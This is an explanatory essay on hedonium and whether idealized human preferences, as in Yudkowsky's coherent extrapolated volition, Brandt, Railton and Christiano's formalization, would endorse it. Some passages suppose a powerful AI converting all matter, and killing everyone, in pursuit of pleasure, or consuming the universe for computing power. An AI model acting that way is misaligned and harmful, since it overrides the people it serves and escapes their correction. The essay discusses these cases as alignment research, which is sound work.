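# Whether Idealized Human Preferences Would Endorse Hedonium

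## What is hedonium, and what would it mean to endorse it?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, without any mental faculty that pleasure does not need. It comes up mostly in moral philosophy and in writing about the far future, in discussions of what an advanced civilization, or a powerful AI acting for it, should do with the stars and planets it can reach. Some proposals would have such an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on the wishes that humanity's idealized selves would share. If those selves wanted hedonium, the AI would make it, possibly out of all the matter it could reach. People disagree about whether idealized selves would want hedonium, partly because they have different ideas of what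 it is and what counts as wanting it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard description of hedonium in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only final goal is pleasure. It makes computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Euphoria doesn't require a complete human mind, so the AI simplifies the minds to free resources for more pleasure. It might keep the reward circuitry and drop memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). It might simulate what remains only coarsely, ignoring the finer workings of neurons, or look up stored answers to calculations that recur. It might also let many minds share most of their machinery. Bostrom thought it unclear how desirable the result would be, even setting aside the worry that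 such simplified minds would feel nothing.

All of this is still speculation. *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, a June 2026 post on the EA Forum (an effective altruism discussion site), argues that the project is worth attempting but says that nobody has tried it or even drawn up a blueprint.

### Where the word comes from

EA Forum's *Hedonium*, a short encyclopedia entry, credits the word to a March 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagined computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using much less energy. Hedonium is such hardware designed to produce as many units of pleasure ("hedons") per joule as possible, and "dolorium" is the equivalent for pain. Shulman's default guess, on grounds of symmetry, was that a joule would produce as much pleasure as pain.

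The ambition to maximize pleasure is much older than the word "hedonium". Pablo Stafforini's quotation page *Hedonium* sets Bostrom's passage beside one from 1881, in which the economist Francis Edgeworth hoped for a social science to match celestial mechanics. Edgeworth thought that, just as particles obey a maximum principle for energy, souls might realize "the maximum energy of pleasure".

"Orgasmium" is an earlier name for hedonium. "Utilitronium" is a broader term. LessWrong's *Utilitronium*, a wiki page from a forum about rationality and AI, defines it as fairly uniform matter optimized for maximum utility, whatever the goal. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips, which feel nothing. For an agent with more complicated values, no uniform matter is best. Hedonium is therefore the utilitronium of people who think that only pleasure matters, and calling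 it utilitronium without that qualification assumes they are right, which is in dispute. In Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), however, the philosopher David Pearce uses "utilitronium" for matter optimized for bliss.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), defines hedonium as whatever arrangement of matter gives the most pleasure per kilogram and second. A society whose members compose music, raise children, argue about physics and feel wonderful nearly all the time would not meet this definition. Most of its energy goes to bodies, memories and perceptions, and a pleasure maximizer would treat most of that as overhead. Human brains fall far short of the standard, so an AI that applied it everywhere would kill everyone, including the members of the happy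 society.

Häggström measures pleasure per kilogram per second, while Shulman measured it per joule. The two measures could favour different designs. A material that used energy quickly to produce pleasure might score very well per kilogram but badly per joule. The better choice would depend on whether matter or energy ran out first.

### How intense would the pleasure be?

The definition of hedonium doesn't guarantee that it would be ecstatic, though people tend to picture it that way. LessWrong's entry, for example, describes a substance "in a constant state of supreme bliss". Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, points out that a hedonistic utilitarian (someone who wants the greatest total of pleasure minus pain) cares about the total, not the peak intensity. It is an open question whether concentrating pleasure in a few minds or spreading it across many would produce the largest total.

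*The potatium shockwave* (Trammell 2019) argues for creating many mediocre experiences rather than fewer intense ones. It assumes that the costs of creating experiences are convex, meaning that each further step up in intensity takes more resources than the one before. Self-replicating robots spreading through space would then produce more total welfare, the utilitarian's own standard, by creating a mix of mediocre experiences than by stopping to optimize each planet fully.

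Suppose that running a mind takes 1 unit of energy, and that giving it pleasure of intensity *x* takes another *x*² units. The AI has 1,010 units available.

| Intensity of pleasure | Cost per mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 505 | 505 |
| 3 | 10 | 101 | 303 |
| 10 | 101 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a mind needs *F* units of resources to run before it feels any pleasure, plus units equal to the square of its pleasure's intensity. If *F* is 1 and 1,010 units are available, they could run ten ecstatic minds at intensity 10 or a thousand barely happy minds at intensity 0.1. Either way, the total pleasure is 100, whereas 505 mildly happy minds at intensity 1 produce 505. The total is greatest when the intensity equals the square root of *F*, so raising *F* from 1 to 100 raises the best intensity from 1 to 10. In Bostrom's picture,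 the AI strips out memory and language, but the more it strips out, the fewer resources each mind needs to run and, in this model, the milder its pleasure should be.

However, Trammell adds that over a finite period, expansion through space brings diminishing returns, so using each planet more intensively becomes worthwhile again. The toy example gives a similar result when matter is limited. If the AI can reach only enough matter for 101 minds, its best plan is to spend 10 units on each, and the intensity rises to 3.

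Nobody knows how quickly the resources needed to produce pleasure grow with its intensity, so we can't conclude that hedonium would be mild. But creating as much pleasure as possible and creating the most intense pleasure possible may lead to quite different universes, and someone drawn to the most intense pleasure might not want the greatest total. The mild version resembles Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which a huge population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

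Knutsson's more basic complaint is that nobody has explained what a hedon is. To say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, we would first need to know what counts as one unit of each, and Knutsson thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. A leading proposal takes the unit to be a just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that a subject can detect. This unit is hard to apply to people and harder to apply to hardware that doesn't exist yet, and we might think that building a machine to accumulate just noticeable differences was cheating. The complaint applies to the table above as much as to Shulman, since both add up pleasures as though they came in standard sizes. It doesn't make hedonium meaningless, because we can still compare a universe of simple blissful minds with a universe of people, but the "as possible" in the definition implies a precision that nobody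 can yet supply.

### What makes a life go well

Whether turning galaxies into hedonium seems wonderful or wasteful depends a lot on one's theory of well-being. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the three standard theories.

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. On this view, knowledge and friendship matter only because they bring pleasure or prevent suffering, so a mind that had the pleasure without the friends would lack nothing good in itself.

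Desire theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. It often agrees with hedonism, because people want what they expect to enjoy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* gives an example where the two disagree, in which a monk chooses to fast for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling.

Objective-list theory holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Pleasure is usually on the list too. A hedonium mind would have a great deal of pleasure but almost none of the other goods.

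Hedonists and objective-list theorists therefore disagree less than it may seem. As Pummer (2017) notes, most philosophers who think that several things are good for people accept that pleasure is one of them, and disagree with hedonists only over whether it is the only one. An objective-list theorist could easily think hedonium has some value and still be appalled by the idea of a universe containing nothing else. On a desire theory, a mind benefits only when its desires are fulfilled, so a mind simple enough to have no desires might have no well-being at all, however pleasant its experience. But if living people wanted hedonium to exist, making it would fulfil those people's desires.

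Philosophers also disagree about what pleasure is, which affects what hedonium would have to contain. *AI Wellbeing* contrasts two accounts. Bramble treats pleasure as a particular feeling, present in every pleasant experience in small amounts that are hard to pick out. Kagan treats it as a dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds vary in loudness. If Bramble is right, an engineer might hope to produce the feeling by itself. On Kagan's account, that looks like trying to produce loudness without a sound, so hedonium would have to contain at least some simple experience that is pleasant.

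All of these theories concern what is good *for someone*, which is a separate question from what is worth creating. A hedonist about well-being could agree that a hedonium mind would have a very good life and still see no reason to create one, because they think morality is about making people happy rather than adding more happy people. Someone else might think a great symphony makes the universe better even if it improves nobody's life. Hedonism supports filling the universe with hedonium only if new pleasure is worth creating wherever it can exist and more of it is always better. Classical utilitarians usually accept both claims, which is why Pearce thinks they seem ethically committed to converting all accessible matter and energy into hedonium, including humans and other animals.

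### Full, partial and passive endorsement

Full endorsement means wanting hedonium to fill the universe, as Pearce's classical utilitarian does. This attitude is very demanding, because someone who holds it prefers hedonium to every other use of every galaxy, including the one their own family lives in.

Partial endorsement means wanting some, but not all, of the universe to become hedonium. The most famous example comes from Bostrom. If the morally best act is whichever one produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, an AI instructed to do what is right would turn everything into hedonium. Bostrom suggests letting it convert almost everything, some hundred billion galaxies, but keeping a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. He leans towards this option and holds that a person can choose it while placing great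 weight on morality.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Häggström doesn't see how Bostrom can justify preferring to keep the Milky Way as a preserve while the rest of the universe becomes hedonium. The other hundred billion galaxies are irrelevant to the choice because they become hedonium either way. Within the Milky Way, the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings in place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the standard Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument, this would be far worse than every wrong anyone has ever committed on Earth. Pointing to the hedonium elsewhere is like excusing a murder by pointing to the seven billion people still alive. Häggström admits that he shares the preference for the preserve. His objection seems right, but it applies only to someone who thinks morality is purely a matter of total pleasure. A person who values both hedonium and human civilization,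 and wants some of each, can consistently prefer the preserve.

Passive endorsement is weaker and means only not objecting. A woman who finds the idea of hedonium dull might still let her neighbours convert a distant galaxy that nobody else will ever use. A partial endorser would give something up to see that galaxy converted, but this woman would give up nothing to bring this about or to stop it. She may well object, though, if her neighbours propose to convert the Milky Way.

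### Is it good, do people want it, and would they?

Arguments about hedonium often conflate whether it is good, whether people now want it, and whether they would want it on reflection. LessWrong's entry describes a common example. Some people think that tiling the universe with hedonium would be good, while others find it undesirable and argue from this that human values don't all reduce to happiness. That is a reasonable point about what people value today, but it is weak evidence of what they would value after much more thought, unless their distaste would survive that thought. A hedonist will also ask why anyone's distaste, present or future, should count as evidence about what is good.

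The questions of whether hedonium is good and whether people would want it after thinking hard could have different answers. In the 2021 paper, Häggström considers what would follow if hedonism's conclusion were an objective moral truth and humans could nonetheless choose an AI's values. They would have to decide whether to do what is best for humanity or what is best for the universe. This is a dilemma only because hedonium could be good even if nobody wanted it. Häggström is inclined to think that no objective morality exists. If so, there may be no fact about whether hedonium is objectively good, but there could still be facts about whether people would want it on reflection. Some philosophers define "good" as whatever a person would want under ideal conditions, which makes the two questions equivalent, but this is a substantive position that many hedonists reject.

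An AI built to do what is right would need to know whether hedonium is good, while one built to follow idealized preferences would need to know what people would want on reflection. It couldn't learn that from a poll of present opinion, because people's views might change. A utilitarian student who wants hedonium everywhere at twenty might, after a thousand years of thought, want it in only a small share of the universe, and somebody who recoils from it today might come to want it.

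## How would an AI work out what people would want on reflection?

Suppose there are two boxes, A and B, and box B contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond but guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him the diamond. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses this case to distinguish Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his "volition", which is for box B.

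Anyone who knows where the diamond is can work out Fred's volition by imagining that he knows too. It is much harder to work out what he would want an AI to do with the galaxies. Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could say anything useful about designing one. Yet some of his present wishes apply. He wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

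Yudkowsky proposed that an AI start from a detailed model of each living person's mind. The AI would estimate what opinions each person would hold if they were given new knowledge, thought for a year, and then had another fifty years to grow up. Those opinions are the person's idealized preferences, and the AI would act on the ones that people share.

Having an AI work out what people would want on reflection is a form of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for working out its aims, rather than a list of them. The approach is attractive because programmers can choose the wrong aims. If a programmer who felt sure of hedonism wrote it into a powerful AI, the AI would produce hedonium, and nobody would have a chance to reconsider. Yudkowsky complained that people who had "Four Great Moral Principles" for an AI never asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong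 principles.

### The four conditions

CEV is about what people would wish if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the kind of people they would like to be, and had spent longer maturing in each other's company. Yudkowsky's paper doesn't discuss hedonium, but we can ask how each condition might affect someone's opinion of it.

Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. A woman may oppose hedonium because she believes that minds without memory or perception would feel nothing. If she learned that they would feel bliss, she would lose that objection, though she might have others. A man may support hedonium because he assumes that such minds would feel bliss. If he learned that they would feel nothing, he would have no reason left to want it. So the facts could destroy the case for hedonium by themselves, but they probably couldn't establish it by themselves. (Whether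 "knowing more" includes knowing what hedonium's bliss is like from the inside is a separate problem.)

Yudkowsky illustrates thinking faster with someone who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Extra thought would favour hedonium if it persuaded people that they value everything else only as a means to pleasure, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick more or less believed. But people might also find that they could get what they wanted from hedonium without making any. For example, someone who supports it because they can't bear the amount of suffering in nature might realize that ending the suffering would be enough.

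To illustrate the condition about the people we wish we were, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that the real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, and a Fred with less of it would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

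A hedonist could compare revulsion at hedonium to Fred's hatred, calling it a reflex against strange minds that a kinder person wouldn't have. The comparison works only for people who would reject their revulsion as a reason to oppose hedonium, as Fred already rejects hatred as a reason to kill. Many people who dislike hedonium think their reasons are good. Wishing to be kinder might lead people to care more about the happiness of minds very unlike their own. But people also wish to be wiser, braver and better friends, and someone who had become all of these might regret a universe in which nobody else could.

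Yudkowsky included the last condition because he didn't want the AI to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. Extrapolated people would argue with and influence each other. This probably makes them less likely to endorse hedonium, since others would object to extreme conclusions that a person reasoning alone might accept. But enthusiasm for hedonism might also spread through a group as easily as any other enthusiasm. Yudkowsky thought the process might leave out some social forces as not worth extrapolating, and his example was a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

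This differs from forecasting what people will come to want. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference site about AI alignment, advises against relying on forecasts because in a thousand years everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. Arbital's test concerns how people change their minds, whatever they end up believing. A change counts if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A hedonist may feel that the word "accidentally" prejudges the matter, but people who reasoned their way to bliss would pass this test, unlike those who stumbled into it.

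### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

Yudkowsky needed some way to say how far an AI should trust an extrapolation, and he defined four rough quantities.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. If the best possible prediction is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana shows spread. A student's volition also shows spread if she might become a hedonist depending on which books she happens to read first.

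Muddle is inconsistency in a person's volition, such as not wanting a banana once you have it but complaining indignantly if you don't get it. Similarly, someone might be appalled if an AI made hedonium, but equally appalled by the loss of all that bliss if it didn't.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, you would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

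Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions have little muddle or spread and face no strong disagreement. It rises as more people agree, feel more strongly, or have a more settled philosophy behind their wishes, and falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts less.

In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" in CEV means the AI should act only on the parts of an extrapolated volition that cohere, and should keep acceptable options open elsewhere. The word isn't a prediction that people will agree. Arbital gives the example of people who all want not to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Hedonium could fall into either category. To most people, turning the Earth into hedonium looks like an outcome to prevent, as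 with the paperclips, while turning a galaxy that nobody else will ever use into hedonium looks more like a matter to leave alone, as with the toppings.

### Cheesecake and hedonium

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed that steering the future into one narrow outcome should require more agreement than ruling an outcome out. A universe full of hedonium is an extremely narrow outcome, since it fixes how nearly all matter will be used for billions of years. The AI would therefore need something close to consensus to bring it about, but much less agreement to prevent it, because preventing it would leave every other future available.

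Distance and spread make the difference larger. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason that we can understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

If we replace the cheesecake with hedonium, the AI still wouldn't fill the universe with it, even given an 80% chance that our distant selves would want that. There is no hedonium yet to protect, but the AI would have a reason to prevent anything that would make hedonium impossible, such as a ban that nobody could ever repeal.

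The substitution is imperfect because the case for hedonium is easy to grasp, whereas the cheesecake matters for a reason that no living person can grasp. Jeremy Bentham's readers could follow the main premise of the case for hedonium in 1789, and many people who reject that premise still understand it. Hedonium may therefore lie at medium distance, and the AI would have less reason to discount a wish for it than a wish for cheesecake. The AI would still have to allow for the 20% chance that nobody would want hedonium.

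The same rule could restrain people who wanted hedonium now. Suppose everyone voted tomorrow to convert the universe into hedonium, and the AI could predict that their wiser selves would regret it. The regret would be hypothetical, since nobody would be left to feel it. Yudkowsky wanted warnings from our wiser selves to have a great deal of force, even if those selves were too distant for us to understand.

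### A divided humanity

Suppose that, after extrapolation, 15% of people strongly want hedonium to fill the universe, 60% are firmly against it, and the other 25% are too hard to predict. Yudkowsky gave no formula for coherence, so any conclusion about what people want overall can only be rough.

The split would be 40% in favour and 60% against if all of the unpredictable people were in favour, and 15% to 85% if they were all against. Neither is close to strong agreement on hedonium, so the AI wouldn't convert the universe. It would probably also rule out full conversion, since 60% firmly want to prevent it and preventing one narrow outcome takes relatively little agreement.

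The AI might not ban hedonium altogether, however. Futures with some hedonium are far more varied than futures with only hedonium, and Yudkowsky's rule requires more agreement to rule out a wider range of futures. Some of the 60% may also object only to losing the Earth or the Milky Way and have no opinion about hedonium in a remote galaxy. With 15% strongly in favour and another 25% who might join them, the AI could well leave the matter open.

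The result changes if the opposition is weak and conflicted. Yudkowsky remarked that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Suppose the 60% who oppose hedonium are only uneasy about it and would be just as uneasy about denying bliss to trillions of minds. For 10% to balance 60%, each person in the minority must count six times as much as each person in the majority. At that rate, the 15% who want hedonium would outweigh the 60% by 90 to 60.

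In a simple weighted vote that left out the unpredictable people, the supporters of hedonium would win and the universe would become hedonium. They wouldn't win under the 2004 rule, because countering an objection is easier than creating agreement. They could probably defeat a ban, but they would be only 15% of humanity, far too few to steer the whole future into one outcome.

A determined minority is most likely to succeed when it is trying to stop something. Arbital suggests that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. By the same reasoning, if 85% of people mildly favoured turning everything into hedonium, the 15% who badly wanted to go on living could probably stop them.

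### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules before he finished the paper, and he left both versions in. He decided that he had confused describing a nice world to live in with describing the AI's first step, which he called the initial dynamic. That step only has to find out what arrangement people would want next, which might be a different way of extrapolating volitions, a legislature, or no AI at all.

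He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence to "auxiliary dynamics", optional features that humanity could add later. They might still be included in the first step, but only if they didn't make it too hard to reach better rules. He thought that if every change required something like unanimity, humanity could get stuck with whatever the programmers had chosen. A strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole process without compromising.

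This removes the guarantee that hedonium would face a high bar. In the divided humanity above, people would first have to settle which rules to use. The firm 60% might want a permanent ban, or they might want rules that gave everyone their own resources, which the 15% could then use to make hedonium. If the firm 60% favoured hedonium instead, the outcome would depend on whether 60% was a strong enough win to change the rules, and Yudkowsky didn't say how strong a win had to be.

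Other parts of the paper still make a quick conversion unlikely. Yudkowsky wanted the first step to avoid irreversible changes, and filling the universe with hedonium would be one. He preferred to begin with a collective decision because humanity could later let individuals decide for themselves, but couldn't go back once it had.

He also guessed that people would want their CEV to apply "emergency first aid" to civilization, looking for an acceptable outcome instead of the best possible one. Direct voting would take over once people were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. An AI like this probably wouldn't fill the universe with anything, although people could still vote for hedonium later.

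As a final check, Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The judge could stop the AI but not change its plan. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no and can't use details of the outcome to get their own way.

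Most people alive today would presumably reject a universe of hedonium. But Yudkowsky wasn't sure that earlier generations should be able to veto the future. Americans in 1800 would have found much of America in 2000 horrifying, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought something about humanity's future would certainly horrify us, however well things went. A judge shown a universe of hedonium would have to decide whether it was a malfunction or moral progress, and she might be horrified in either case.

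### What if hedonists have a decisive argument?

Yudkowsky held that CEV would reflect any moral argument so compelling that every open-minded human who heard it had to accept it. Extrapolated people would hear the argument, accept it and want what followed from it. So if a hedonist had such an argument, they wouldn't need to convince the programmers.

Yudkowsky doubted that such an argument exists. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of value for people to discover, and expected that humanity would have to find the answer "the hard way", by making the decision. He offered little support for this in the paper, but his promise to the hedonist doesn't depend on it, because the process would still find the argument if he is wrong.

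Hedonism could be true even if the best arguments for it left many people unmoved. Two people can hear the same sound argument with open minds and disagree about which premise to give up, and coherent extrapolated volition would count both of their views. A hedonist who thinks that pleasure is good whatever anyone wants might therefore prefer an AI instructed to do what is morally right.

An argument can also persuade everyone without being any good. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain of anyone who sees it. It also considers a pill that makes people think murder is right, though murder would still be wrong after they took it. So the AI should count only the kinds of argument that people would endorse as valid.

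This requirement is hard to apply to hedonium. An hour of overwhelming bliss might turn almost anybody into a hedonist. The AI should count that change if people learned something true about pleasure from the hour, but ignore it if the hour worked like the pill. To tell which had happened, the AI would have to use people's own standards for a good argument, and those standards may not cover the case.

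### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

Philosophers described idealized preferences long before anyone suggested using them to guide an AI. Their accounts differ in ways that affect whether such preferences would endorse hedonium. Imagine a violin teacher who finds hedonium repellent, largely because the idea of pure pleasure makes her think of heroin addicts. She also loves her pupils and believes music is worth having for its own sake.

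Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, makes no logical mistakes, and faces no praise, blame or pressure. Brandt thought people acquire many desires and aversions by conditioning, sometimes from atypical examples, and that thinking about the facts could gradually remove such desires and aversions.

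The violin teacher might repeatedly picture minds that have no withdrawal symptoms and no neglected children, until her revulsion fades. Her love of music could survive because it doesn't rest on a mistake. She might end up passively endorsing hedonium in distant galaxies while still wanting concerts in this one. A colleague who started with different desires could become a hedonist after the same treatment. Brandt's test doesn't require them to agree, and it includes no rule for what an AI should do if they disagree.

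In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton imagined a version of a person with full information and perfect reasoning. On his account, a person's good is what this idealized version would want the ordinary person to want, if the idealized version were about to take the ordinary person's place. Arbital lists Railton's account among the closest academic predecessors of extrapolated volition.

The adviser's own wishes can differ from the adviser's advice. The violin teacher's adviser might be a convinced hedonist and still want her to care about music for its own sake, because people who aim only at pleasure often get less of it. An AI might make hedonium if it acted on the adviser's own wishes, but it would help with the concerts if it acted on the advice. Railton's account is also about what is good for one person, so it may not apply to a galaxy she will never see or hear of.

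### Christiano's formalization

Yudkowsky's conditions are vague, and he called them poetic himself. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal precisely. As far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

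Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world *w*, written *U*(*w*), as how good a person would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected value of *U*.

The LessWrong discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* describes how Christiano's proposal would specify an "idealized process of reflection". The proposal uses recordings of one person's brain to define a mathematical model, *H*, that fits them. It then places *H* in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer, *T*. The simulated person can make a pleasant place to live, create copies of herself or other people to work with, and think for as long as she likes. Eventually she gives *T* a calculation that outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The calculation can include a simulation of the outside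 world and of the AI itself, so the number can depend on what the AI does.

The AI only has to reason about what the process of reflection would conclude, without running it, much as we can be fairly confident that a decent person would give a low score to a world full of torture. Hedonium is a harder case, and an AI might remain unsure about it for a long time. One participant in the discussion worried that an AI might consume the universe for the computing power it needed to find the answer.

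If the violin teacher were the person in the model, her conclusion would apply everywhere. No 60% majority could outweigh her, and no rule would demand extra agreement for a narrow outcome. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that she would end up scoring a universe of hedonium at 1 and a 20% chance that she would score it at 0, and is certain that she would score a flourishing human civilization at 0.5. The expected scores are then 0.8 for hedonium and 0.5 for civilization, so an AI that has to choose between them makes hedonium. With the same 80%, Yudkowsky wouldn't have let the AI do more than protect the cheesecakes. The violin teacher could build similar caution into her calculation, but only if she thought of it.

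She might also change in ways that don't count as reflection. *Formalizing value extrapolation* also raises the objection that somebody with an unlimited computer could easily drift into giving herself pleasure. She might start with an attractive simulated companion and put off the question forever. If she did finally answer, she might recommend bliss for everyone because she had been living in it. A conclusion reached that way would be suspect under Arbital's version of extrapolation, but in Christiano's formalization it would become the AI's goal unless she had taken precautions.

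Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a related procedure in which no single line of thought has to run for long. A person has a few days to answer a question, with help from an oracle, *J*, that instantly answers any other question. If *R*(*J*) is the set of answers she gives with the oracle's help, her considered judgement is a *J* for which *J* = *R*(*J*), meaning that further reflection doesn't change her answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, but there may be several.

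Suppose somebody asks the violin teacher whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting, and she puts the question to the oracle and accepts its answer. Her answer will then match the oracle's, whether that is yes or no. Yes and no both satisfy the equation, so an AI can't use it to decide which one to act on. To avoid this circle, she would have to ask the oracle only smaller questions, such as whether a particular argument for hedonism is valid, and then make up her own mind.

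## Does the complexity of human values rule hedonium out?

Many people think it is obvious that reflection wouldn't lead to hedonium, because human beings care about far too many things for pure pleasure to satisfy them. Yudkowsky gave this thought its best-known form in several essays between 2007 and 2009. It rests on the complexity of value, the thesis that no short principle captures everything humans value. Applied to hedonium, the argument goes roughly like this:

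1. Evolution gave humans many separate drives.
2. People value the objects of these drives for their own sake, and not only for the pleasure they bring.
3. Reflection would preserve these values.
4. Hedonium would satisfy only one of them, the desire for pleasure.
5. Therefore an AI that fills the universe with hedonium has the wrong goal.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, since a person with many values might still prefer an outcome that satisfies only one of them.

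### Where the drives came from

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) begins by asking why people don't care only about copying their genes, when natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of an organism's genes. People who cared only about that would eat only because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and they would see no point in contraception.

Animals had to eat long before anyone could work out how eating served genetic fitness. Nobody had a clear concept of fitness before the twentieth century. Over millions of years, animals evolved brains that rewarded them for behavior that tended to go with reproduction, such as eating sugar and fat, building nests and helping siblings. In Yudkowsky's phrase, a single goal had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of the same rewards.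 People therefore love chocolate and Bach whether or not either leaves them with more children.

This history is plausible, but a hedonist can accept all of it. Apples taste good, so people learn how to get more of them. Learning like this gives people many sources of reward, but they might still care about each one only because it is rewarding. Someone with forty favourite restaurants may go to all of them for the food. Neuroscientists have separated wanting a reward from enjoying it, which complicates the hedonist's reading. Still, the evolutionary history isn't enough by itself to show that people value anything apart from pleasure.

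### The discovery pill

Yudkowsky once met the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible, but said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that actual science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that was possible too, so he would make sure never to take one, and the two men were surprised by each other's attitudes.

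Yudkowsky opens *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) by recounting his exchange with Stock, which he uses to show that he values discovery apart from the joy of it. If he cared only about joy, Stock's promise of more joy would have been a reason to take the pill, but he treated that promise as a reason not to take it.

Yudkowsky doesn't deny that happiness plays a part in most of what people do. But for all value to reduce to happiness, happiness would have to be the only result anybody cares about, and that is much harder to show than that it is the most important one. He also cares how people come to be happy. He would think humanity had done worse with its future if a hidden puppet master had arranged everyone's lives, even if nobody ever found out.

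The story is good evidence about Yudkowsky. It is weaker evidence about people in general, since he was talking to a counterexample. (Experiments on the experience machine, a hypothetical device that offers pleasure without reality, are a better guide to how many people would side with Stock.)

Refusing the pill is also different from refusing hedonium. The pill would replace the intellectual work in Yudkowsky's life, but a hedonium mind in an empty galaxy would replace nobody's work, and it never wanted to discover anything. Someone could consistently refuse the pill and be indifferent to hedonium in that galaxy. Yudkowsky isn't indifferent, and he thinks that turning into a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's potential, but that is a further preference, separate from his objection to the pill.

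He concedes to the hedonist that a screensaver producing beautiful pictures nobody ever sees has no value. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it.

### Frankena's list

Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of about eighteen things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes pleasure and happiness, along with life, health, truth, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, justice, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

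A hedonist will say that people want things other than happiness because those things make them happy. Suppose an AI cares only about happiness but can make only small changes to a country's laws. A bit more freedom usually makes people a bit happier, so the AI might well push for freedom, and anyone watching might conclude that it valued freedom.

Now suppose it can rearrange matter however it likes. It can build a huge number of brains and set each one to maximum happiness. The plan would leave out freedom, which would use up resources without making those brains any happier. Arbital recommends the same check whenever someone claims that people want one thing only as a means to another. The check is to look for a third option that would achieve the supposed end better, and ask whether people who got it would still miss the first thing. If they would, they didn't want the first thing only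 as a means.

A hedonist can accept every step of this argument and welcome the result, so it proves less than it seems to. It does show that someone who thinks only happiness matters can't also expect a future full of free people with friends, and has to choose between the two. Most people presumably choose the free people, but anyone who chooses hedonium hasn't made a mistake about what freedom leads to.

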